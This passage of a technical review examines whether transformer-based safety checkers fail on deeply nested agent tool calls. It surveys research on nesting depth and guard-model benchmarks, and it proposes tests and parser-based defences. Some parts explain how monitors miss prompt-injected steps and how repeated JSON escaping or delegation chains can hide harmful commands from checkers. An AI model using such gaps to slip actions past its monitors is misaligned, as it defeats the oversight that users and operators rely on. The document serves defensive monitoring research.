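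The evidence in the same paper fits poorly with the idea that the number of layers limits nesting depth. GPT-2 models with four and eight layers, both trained on expressions with at most five levels, never differed by more than one percentage point at any depth up to ten. If layers were the limit, the larger model should have managed several more levels. The paper also reports what answer each layer of a six-layer model would give for a few sample expressions. At depth two, the model gave the right answer 89% probability by the third layer. But at depths three, four and five, it became confident at the fifth layer each time, instead of one layer later for each added level.

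Zhang and colleagues trained models with 2, 4, 8 and 12 layers on nested plans, varying the maximum nesting depth in training. They then measured the deepest plans each model could solve at least half the time.

| Deepest plans in training | Deepest plans solved at least half the time |
|---|---|
| 2 levels | 2 levels |
| 4 | 4–5 |
| 6 | 6–9 |
| 8 | 9–12 |

The ranges cover all the models that learned their training depths. The number of layers, the width of the network and the positional encoding had no systematic effect. A two-layer model trained on eight levels handled deeper nesting than a 12-layer model trained on four. These results fit poorly with the paper's theory, which assumes that the depth a model can resolve is proportional to its number of layers. In the main experiments, on a number puzzle called Countdown, the best accuracies with 12, 24 and 48 layers were also within a point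 of each other, though a cap on output length lowered all of them.

The one good defence of He's position is that matching brackets is easier than evaluating an expression. Yao and colleagues' two-layer design finds the matching bracket by counting, without evaluating what the brackets contain. Boolean expressions have no obvious shortcut of this kind, because the value of the outer part can depend on the value of the inner part. The number of layers might therefore limit how deeply nested an expression a model can evaluate, even though it doesn't limit bracket matching.

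The comparison of four- and eight-layer models doesn't settle whether the number of layers limits nesting depth, because both models were trained to the same depth. If training depth was the tighter limit, the extra layers could not have helped. Testing this would require training models of different sizes to evaluate expressions with, say, 20 levels and seeing whether the smaller ones fail first. Neither He nor Zhang and colleagues did so.

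Other evidence also points to training as the cause. Wei's main model is a neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all apply the same small learned rule repeatedly until the grid stops changing. It has no fixed number of steps, so it can't run out of layers. Trained on mostly flat expressions, it still failed from the second level of brackets on, just as the transformer did. Schulz and colleagues conjecture that a two-layer transformer could represent their bracket grammar to very deep nesting, but that gradient descent, the standard training method, doesn't find the right weights.

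At the depths tested so far, training depth is the better-supported explanation. This is fairly good news for developers, who can change training data more easily than architecture. It also means that switching to a larger model is unlikely to help if the guard's training data stop at one level of wrapping.

### Training on deeper examples

The obvious fix is to add deeper examples to the training data. This worked reliably in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but the models never got more than four levels beyond the deepest examples they had seen. Wei's result is similar. When expressions two to four levels deep made up about 30% of the training data, the transformer handled pure nesting, such as "(((id)))", to a depth of seven, three levels beyond the deepest added examples.

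The retraining that produced this gain also lowered the transformer's accuracy on flat expressions, from 100% to 74.5% at 100 tokens, 82% at 500 and 75% at 1,000, where guessing would give 50%. The cellular automaton showed the same trade-off. Because two such different architectures behaved alike, Wei attributes the trade-off to the training procedure, which used no examples longer than 12 tokens.

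The purely nested test strings that Wei describes are all valid, so part of the improvement could come from the model becoming more likely to accept any string with brackets. That could also explain some of the errors on long flat strings, half of which were invalid. Measuring accuracy separately on valid and invalid strings would show whether this happened.

The trade-off may not be general. Yao and colleagues' transformers handled ten levels of nesting on strings of up to 1,400 symbols after training on strings of up to 700. Their task was different, but their training data included strings that were both long and deep, which a 12-token string can't be. A developer who adds nested examples to a guard's training set should probably add long ones too, then test the guard on both.

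### Repeating the computation

Instead of training on every depth, a system can solve the innermost part, write down the result and start again on a simpler problem. He built such a loop from two small GPT-2 models, a locator and a replacer. It works on postfix expressions, in which the operator follows its inputs, so that "0-" means NOT 0. Each pass has four steps:

1. The locator marks every place where a piece that can be solved immediately ends.
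2. The program cuts the expression after each mark.
3. The replacer rewrites each segment, putting the value in place of the solved piece and copying the rest. For example, "1+\*0-" becomes "1+\*1".
4. The program joins the segments, and the next pass begins with one level fewer.

Both the loop and an ordinary transformer were trained on problems with at most five levels of nesting. On Boolean expressions with 12 levels, the loop was right 66.7% of the time and the transformer 51.8%. Guessing scores 50%, so the loop did about as well as a system that solves a third of the problems and guesses the rest. The loop's advantage was clearer on arithmetic with three-digit numbers, where guessing is useless. The ordinary transformer's accuracy was close to 0% at eight levels, while the loop's declined much more slowly.

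The comparison isn't quite even, because the locator's training labels show where each solvable piece ends, while the ordinary transformer learned from final answers. Repetition alone was not enough, since accuracy fell to zero by a depth of eight when He removed the locator and replacer but kept the loop. Errors also accumulate over the passes, so a system that makes 12 passes must get each one right about 99.1% of the time to be right 90% of the time overall.

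A looped transformer runs the same layers many times and adds each pass's output back to the input, so the amount of computation can grow with the problem. Wei dismisses this design in one sentence, because it works on individual tokens, and didn't test it. The argument is weak, since a looped transformer would remove the limit on layers that Wei blames. But if the real obstacle is the nesting depth of the training examples, more passes won't be enough. Wei's cellular automaton, which is loosely related to the looped transformer, also needed deeper training examples. With them, it reached ten levels of pure nesting, compared with the transformer's seven, so repeated computation may help a model learn more from deep examples.

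Another option is to give the network a stack. Bhattamishra and colleagues describe earlier recurrent networks with an added stack or similar memory that generalized well on bracket languages. These networks were hard to train and performed poorly on practical language tasks, which may explain why LSTMs without a stack remained the standard.

### Splitting a problem into separate calls

Zhang and colleagues left the model unchanged and used ordinary software to divide each deep plan into shallow ones. If subgoal a contains b, b contains c, and c contains d, the software produces three inputs: a containing an empty b, b containing an empty c, and c containing d. The model processes each input in a fresh context, and the plan counts as solved only if every prediction for every input is correct.

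For plans too deep for a single call, this raised the average success rate from at most 4% to at least 98.7%. Training on deeper plans then reduced the number of calls needed. A model trained on two levels needed 20.8 calls on average for such a plan, while one trained on eight levels needed about 4.5.

The result is less impressive than the numbers make it look, because the software that splits a plan has to find where each subgoal opens and closes. It could then determine the type of every closing bracket without a model. The experiment does establish that the models kept their ability on shallow plans and that depth alone caused the failures.

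In a second, more demanding experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave 11 open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, a list of one-line Python functions that call one another. For example, "bell" calls "door" and adds 1, "door" calls "lamp" and adds 3, and "lamp" adds 2 to its input, so bell(4) is 10. They padded the list with comment lines so that it was 26 lines long at every depth. The models had to answer within eight tokens, which left no room to write out the steps.

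Accuracy was between 88% and 100% with one function, at most 52% with a chain of four, and at most 15% with a chain of eight. Models of this size have dozens of layers, so if layers are the limit, each level of nesting must use many of them. Deeper chains in this test also require more additions, so some of the decline may come from the extra arithmetic. Telling the models which functions were involved, and in what order, barely helped.

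When eight of the models solved one function per call, from the inside out, their accuracy on chains of eight rose from 1–15% to 43–99%. The 43% corresponds to about 90% accuracy per call, compounded over eight calls. Mistral-Small-24B still got 70% of chains of 24 right with this method. Four models could solve two or three levels at once at least 80% of the time, but when they solved chains of eight in these larger steps, they scored only 24% to 51%, compared with 43% to 99% with one level per call.

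The other three models, all from the OLMo-2 family, hardly benefited from separate calls and stayed at 4% to 6% on chains of eight. Even on chains of two they scored only 37% to 59% with separate calls, less than two independent calls at 88% accuracy would give. Perhaps the second call was harder for them because its list has a number where there used to be a function.

### Recursive models with call and return

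In those experiments a program decided how to divide the problem, but a recursive model learns to do this itself. When it reaches a subproblem, it writes a "call" marker followed by the subproblem, and a new copy of the same model starts with only that text. The copy can make further calls, and when it finishes, it writes a "return" marker and its answer. Only the answer goes back to the copy that made the call. The open calls form a stack, and the model reads only the top of it.

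Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, compared this with chain of thought, in which a model writes all its steps in one continuous text and can read all the text so far. Both models were six-layer transformers trained on the same worked solutions to problems like add(square(double(2)), 1), calculated modulo 10. They differed only in whether they could read all the text so far or just the current subproblem.

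In one test, training used solutions of up to 595 tokens and the test solutions were longer. Guessing would score about 10%.

| Length relative to the training limit | Chain of thought | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 3 to 5 times | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

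In the other test, the training solutions had at most ten calls open at once, and the test solutions had more. Accuracy with chain of thought fell steadily as the calls went deeper, while the recursive model stayed accurate. So writing out the steps doesn't by itself let a model generalize to deeper nesting, even though it adds passes through the layers.

Yang and colleagues also rule out, at least in theory, the explanation that the full record is too hard to use. They prove that a chain-of-thought transformer can work out from the full record which calls are still open and then imitate the recursive model, with a fixed number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters. In practice, the two models did about equally well on new problems like those in training. The drawback of the full record is that it contains patterns that happen to predict the answer in training but not on other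 problems.

To test whether a model would learn such patterns, they planted six. In one, the value returned by a deeply nested call always equalled the final answer during training, but not in the test. Chain of thought gave the right answer in 7% of test cases and the planted value in 93%. The recursive model, which had no access to that value when it wrote its answer, was right 87% of the time. Across the six patterns, accuracy was between 0.3% and 14.7% for chain of thought and between 86% and 99.7% for the recursive model. The shortcuts were designed to be easy to learn, so the results show that such failures are possible, but don't prove that shortcuts caused the failures on longer and deeper problems.

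The advantage of isolation can be stated exactly. Let $\Pi(x)$ be the part of the full record $x$ that belongs to the current subproblem. A recursive model's next token depends only on $\Pi(x)$, so for any two records

$$\Pi(x) = \Pi(x') \;\Rightarrow\; \hat f(x) = \hat f(x')$$

where $\hat f$ is the model's prediction. If it has learned to handle a subproblem correctly, it will handle the same subproblem correctly at any depth and inside any larger problem. The guarantee doesn't extend to new subproblems. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to 76.4% on the longest solutions to individual subproblems that were longer than any in training.

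It also assumes that the correct answer to a subproblem depends on nothing outside it. This holds in arithmetic, where double(2) is 4 wherever it occurs, but it may not hold for a tool call, which can be harmless or harmful depending on what the agent did before.

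## Nested tool calls and judgements that depend on earlier steps

The experiments on brackets and arithmetic suggest an argument about safety checkers:

1. Transformers fail on inputs nested much more deeply than their training data.
2. Safety checkers are transformers trained on shallow inputs.
3. To judge a nested tool call, a checker has to resolve its nesting.
4. Safety checkers will therefore fail on deeply nested tool calls.

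The first two premises are roughly true of many current checkers. The third is true of only some judgements, so the conclusion is narrower than it seems.

### Training depth of real checkers

The evidence for the first premise comes mainly from small models trained from scratch. A guard model starts from a language model already trained on a lot of code and JSON, so its training depth is unknown and probably greater than that of its safety data. But the pretrained models in Zhang and colleagues' Python experiment also failed on deep chains of calls when they had to answer immediately. The premise therefore seems sound for guards that give an immediate verdict, provided the verdict depends on every level.

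*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) supports the second premise. It describes most existing guards as designed to moderate fixed inputs and outputs. It also reports tests of several guards on single steps from three collections of agent transcripts. In AgentHarm, the user asks for something harmful. The other two, ASB and AgentDojo, test whether planted instructions can take over an ordinary task. The table shows the share of unsafe steps that each guard caught.

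| Guard | AgentHarm | ASB | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 81.3% | 15.5% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 85.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% |
| TS-Guard, trained on agent steps | 97.0% | 93.9% | 89.5% |

TS-Guard's training data included other parts of ASB, so AgentDojo is the fairer test. The published accuracy on AgentDojo implies that TS-Guard wrongly flagged about 7% of safe steps. At that rate, false alarms would accumulate quickly over a long session.

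The two older guards did well only when the request itself was harmful. Their failures on the other collections probably come more from unfamiliar content than from depth, because guards trained on chat had seen few tool calls of any kind. These failures also make the effect of depth harder to measure, since a guard that catches 2% of unsafe steps has little room to get worse on deeper ones.

The second premise may soon be out of date. *UniGuard* (2026) generates its training data using instructions that specify transcripts in which agents delegate tasks to one another, though a manager with a few workers is still shallow nesting. The premise also doesn't apply to most prompted monitors, because they weren't trained for the checking task.

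### Four judgements about nested calls

The third premise is easiest to test on concrete cases. These four involve the shop agent from earlier, and each has a harmful version and a harmless one that the checker must tell apart.

| Case | Harmful version | Harmless version | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous command | A script five levels down deletes the backups | The script lists the backups | The command itself |
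| Revoked permission | The agent emails a supplier after the user has withdrawn permission | The agent sends the email before the withdrawal | The latest decision on that permission |
| Value passed up | The email call contains a call that reads the customer table | The email call contains a call that reads the product list, and a separate call reads the customer table | Which call is inside which |
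| Delegated authority | A sub-agent changes orders on behalf of an agent that may only read them | Every agent in the chain may change orders | The permissions that remain at that point in the chain |

A checker can detect a command that deletes backups by matching the command's text and ignoring the brackets around it, because the command has the same effect at the fifth level of nesting as at the first. The surrounding text matters mostly for avoiding false alarms, such as when the agent is only reading a help page that quotes the command.

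Deep nesting can still disguise a command if each level stores the next one as a JSON string. JSON puts a backslash before every quotation mark and every backslash inside a string, so after $k$ rounds of encoding, a quotation mark has $2^k - 1$ backslashes in front of it, which is 31 at five levels. A command without quotation marks or backslashes stays readable, but a database query full of them may not resemble anything in the checker's training data. The checker would then fail because it didn't recognize the command among the added backslashes, and being able to match brackets wouldn't help.

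For the revoked permission, the checker only has to track one bit per permission, switched on when the user grants it and off when the user withdraws it. This resembles finding the last relevant symbol among filler, a toy task on which Huang and colleagues' transformers failed at longer lengths. A checker could therefore get this case wrong even without nesting, because a lot of text separates the withdrawal from the email. It needs a stack only if permissions expire at the end of a subtask, since it then has to know which subtask has ended.

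Tracking a value passed up through nested calls requires the checker to match brackets. Both versions contain an email call and a call that reads the customer table, and they differ only in whether the second is inside the first. If a function in between can remove customers' names, the checker also has to work through the chain in order, as in the Python experiment. Transcripts often make this easier because they record what each call returned. If the finished email is there with customers' addresses in it, a local match is enough. A checker that must approve the call before it runs doesn't have that result.

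A transcript can look flat and still contain a long chain of dependent tool calls. In *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) describe tool calls as nested if a later call uses an earlier one's result as an argument, even if the agent makes them one after another. They found that looped transformers generally handled multi-step tool use better with more repetitions of the loop.

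The best looped model solved 37% of the tasks in NESTful, a benchmark of tool calls that depend on earlier ones, compared with 9.5% for a Llama model of similar size after the same fine-tuning. This comparison may overstate the looped model's advantage, because Qwen3-1.7B solved none of the tasks after the same fine-tuning, while its publicly released instruction-tuned version solved 13%. All these models were writing calls, which may be harder than checking them.

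For delegated authority, *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a rule that permissions can only narrow along a chain. Let $S(p_i)$ be the permissions of agent $p_i$ and $R(p_i)$ the ones its role normally allows. Treating permissions as sets, the rule is

$$S(p_i) = S(p_{i-1}) \cap R(p_i)$$

Suppose the shop agent may read and change orders. It delegates to a reporting agent that may only read them, which delegates to an export agent whose role allows both. The export agent therefore has permission only to read orders. A checker that considers only the first and last agents would wrongly approve a change to an order, because both of their roles allow it.

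As each agent calls the next, the checker needs to store only the current set of permissions. When the export agent finishes and the shop agent resumes, the checker has to restore the shop agent's wider set, which requires a stack.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a failure in which a worker agent's access token still works after the user cancels the task. To catch this, the checker must connect the cancellation to every agent further down the delegation chain.

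The argument from toy tasks therefore gives a reason to expect checkers to make errors on passed values and delegated authority, but not on a dangerous command that remains readable. It also doesn't cover revoked permissions, which checkers can misjudge at any depth.

### Tracking state over many turns

Evidence on tracking state comes mostly from models that carry out tasks themselves. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested three models on tracking values such as budgets and stock levels over 100 turns. With the full history in the prompt, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, while the models' reasoning stayed much more coherent than correct. Şenol matched the questions for difficulty, so harder questions later on can't explain the decline.

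When a program replaced the history with an exact summary of the current state, accuracy was 52 to 59 points higher. This is a best case, because a summary written by a model would contain mistakes. The models tested were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, and current models would probably stay accurate for longer.

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) had nine models follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. Seven always succeeded on chains of two links, but on chains of 16, none succeeded more than a third of the time. Mittal attributes the decline to the number of steps rather than the length of the context, because shortening the history made the decline steeper in related tasks. But shortening the history may also have removed information the models needed, so the experiment doesn't rule out context length as a cause. Mittal's projections for longer tasks also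 look wrong. A reliability of 0.61 per step gives about 2% success over eight steps, not the published 42%.

A checker's task is easier than an agent's in one respect. An agent's early mistake becomes part of the history it works from, and Mittal's models rarely recovered from one. A checker reads a record that correctly states which permissions the user granted and withdrew, and it may need to make only one judgement.

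A safety checker's training is less favourable, because safety labels usually give only the final verdict. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo $m$, a simple form of state tracking. When the labels gave only the final answer, transformers learned just the easiest versions of the task, while recurrent networks learned harder ones from far fewer examples.

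Intermediate totals helped the transformers a great deal, but only when the transformers wrote them out after reading all the numbers. With sequences of up to 20 numbers modulo 5, a transformer then needed about 1,700 examples, compared with about 2 million when it had to give each total as it read each number. Recurrent networks did better when they gave the totals as they read. By analogy, a prompted monitor might track permissions better if it lists them before its verdict, while a classifier that scores every token as it arrives might benefit from a recurrent state.

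The transformers also learned largely separate solutions for different lengths, so training on short examples did little to help them with longer ones. Tracking whether a permission has been revoked should be easier than keeping a running total, because the latest decision overrides all the earlier ones. None of these experiments tested a safety checker on either task.

### TraceSafe and skill with structured data

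Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on actual checkers in *TraceSafe*. They edited successful tool-calling transcripts so that each contained one of 12 problems, ranging from planted instructions and leaked keys to missing type information. They cut each transcript off at the affected step, kept 90 examples of each problem, and then tested 13 general language models and seven specialized guards.

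Performance correlated at 0.79 with scores on a test of whether models can compare text with structured data, but at only 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. *TraceSafe* concludes that the main obstacle is limited skill with structured data, since a model has to parse nested JSON before it can find the harm in it. If this is right, it supports something close to the third premise.

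The underlying accuracies are poor, however. Balanced accuracy on a yes-or-no verdict ranged from 46% to 63%, and random guessing would score 50%. The published averages for unsafe transcripts seem to include the benign ones by mistake, but recalculating them from the 12 categories still gives only 49% to 63%. Many general models flagged nearly everything. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, flagged every benign transcript when it wasn't given a list of problems to look for. Most of the specialized guards flagged very little, and the largest Qwen3Guard caught about 4% of the unsafe transcripts.

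These correlations are hard to interpret. *TraceSafe* calculates them from F1 scores, and its unsafe transcripts outnumber the benign ones by about 12 to 1. If F1 treats "unsafe" as the positive class, a model that flags everything scores 96%, so a high correlation could partly reflect which models flag most readily. The sample is also only 13 models, so the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4 to 0.9 for the first correlation and from about −0.5 to 0.6 for the second. More capable models may also be better at both structured data and monitoring.

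Another result in the paper counts against parsing as the main obstacle. When the researchers asked Qwen3-14B to sort transcripts into five classes, one benign and four for types of problem, its balanced accuracy rose from 48% to 84%. The JSON was no easier to parse, so the model must have been able to parse much of it already. The other Qwen3 models also improved by more than 25 points, but gpt-oss-120b fell from 63% to 47%. For some models, the wording of the question therefore matters more than the structure of the input.

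*TraceSafe* also reports that accuracy stayed roughly flat as transcripts grew to 22,000 characters, then rose. Checkers were more accurate on transcripts with 15 or more steps than on those with five. The researchers suggest that the fixed tool descriptions take up a smaller share of longer transcripts, which makes odd behaviour easier to notice.

Fifteen steps is reasonable for a short agent task, but 22,000 characters is only about 5,500 tokens. Because each transcript stops at the affected step, almost no benign text comes after the harm. Average accuracy would also rise if models merely flagged long transcripts more readily, since most of the transcripts are unsafe. The result therefore doesn't contradict the losses Martin and Roger found at 800,000 tokens.

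It also doesn't show how nesting affects the checker's performance. In the published examples, a call's arguments are always at the fourth level of nesting, inside a call, which is inside a message, which is inside a list of messages. The researchers didn't vary this depth.

### An experiment that varies only depth

No published test of a safety checker appears to vary nesting depth while holding length fixed, whether the nesting is in JSON, function calls or chains of sub-agents. Zhang and colleagues' function chains come closest, but the models there computed an answer and didn't judge whether a call was safe.

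Their design would be easy to adapt. Each of the four cases would have a harmful and a harmless version at depths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Harmless filler would bring every input to the same length, say 4,000 tokens, which is within the training length of some existing guards. The harmful part would have the same position and take up the same share of the text at every depth.

Two comparisons would help explain any decline in accuracy with depth. The first would use nested objects in half of the inputs and nested strings in the other half, because only strings accumulate backslashes with each level of nesting. The second would compare nested calls with the same calls in a flat list that names each call's parent. If accuracy fell with depth only in the nested version, the nesting itself would be the cause. If it fell in both, the chain of dependencies would be the more likely cause.

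About 200 harmful inputs per depth would be enough to detect a fall in recall from 90% to 80% with reasonable reliability. Measuring a low false positive rate would take many more harmless inputs. The experiment should set the threshold on shallow inputs, as would happen in practice, but it should also report how well scores separate harmful from harmless inputs at each depth. Otherwise a general shift in scores could look like a failure to understand nesting.

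If the argument from toy tasks is right, checkers should get worse at detecting passed values and delegated authority as depth increases, but should detect the dangerous command in nested objects equally well at each depth. The test should include a prompted monitor that can reason before giving its verdict, since writing out the steps might remove much of the problem. It should also include a guard trained on agent transcripts, because an older guard might fail even at depth one.

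### Parsing calls before checking them

Developers don't have to wait for that experiment, because ordinary software can resolve nesting exactly. A JSON parser uses a stack to track nesting, so it handles 20 levels as reliably as two. It could turn a nested call into a list of simple ones for the checker to read. This may help, since Zhang and colleagues' models did far better with one function per call.

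The list has to keep the links between calls. In the passed-up value example, if the harmless email also used the product list and the harmful transcript read that list separately, a plain list of calls would be the same for both versions. An entry such as "email to supplier, using the result of reading the customer table" preserves the difference. *Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* describes a more elaborate version, which turns a transcript into a graph of how data and trust pass between steps before judging it.

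Careless conversion between formats can change what a command does. *QuoteBench* (2026) measured this by placing models' command-line answers into JSON. With a standard encoder, every answer that had worked before still worked. When the software pasted the text in without escaping special characters, the number of tasks GPT-5.5 passed fell from 56 to 19. A similar mistake in a checker's parser could lead it to judge a different command from the one that runs.

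Software can often decide permissions without a learned checker. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), an agent that delegates a task signs a token that narrows its own permissions. Before a call runs, a program follows the tokens from the last agent back to the first and checks at every link that nobody has revoked permission. The program doesn't have to generalize from shallow chains to deep ones, because it repeats the same check at each link. *ToolGate* (2026) similarly keeps an explicit record of the current state and tests each tool call against conditions written in advance.

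In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out which rules can be enforced by a program that allows or blocks each action before it happens. With a few stored values and a counter for each recipient, the program can enforce a spending limit or stop all messages after the user revokes access. A rule against emailing personal data to strangers also requires deciding whether the text contains personal data. Ray leaves that decision to a learned judge, which will sometimes be wrong. This suggests using software to track the state and a safety checker to judge the content.

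A parser fails when it doesn't recognize the structure. For example, an attacker can put a script inside an encoded string, and an agent can delegate in plain English by telling another agent to "use whatever access you need". When the parser can't resolve an input, a developer could send it to a slower monitor or a person.

The same could apply to calls beyond a certain depth. According to *Ultrametric Convergence of Guarded Automata and Applications to Structural Input Validation* (2026), a validator with a depth limit rejects every valid input beyond that limit, though values in database queries rarely need more than three or four levels, an estimate for which the paper gives no data. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) found that in 84.6% of the agent tools it examined, chains of calls within the tool's own code ended within two layers. Calls between agents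 may nest differently, so a developer should measure the depth of real traffic before choosing a limit.

Software also can't restore information that an agent left out when it delegated. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a sub-agent may receive only part of the user's request and then call a tool with credentials that don't identify the user. A sub-agent can also leave out information when it reports back. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) describes a test with a forged file that gave no source for its claims. A strong model that read the file itself nearly always noticed that the source was missing. When a weaker sub-agent summarized the file for it, only 96 of 180 summaries mentioned the missing source, and the strong model accepted the forged claim 75 times. A checker that reads only the main agent's transcript would have the same incomplete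 summary, so it needs the sub-agents' transcripts as well.
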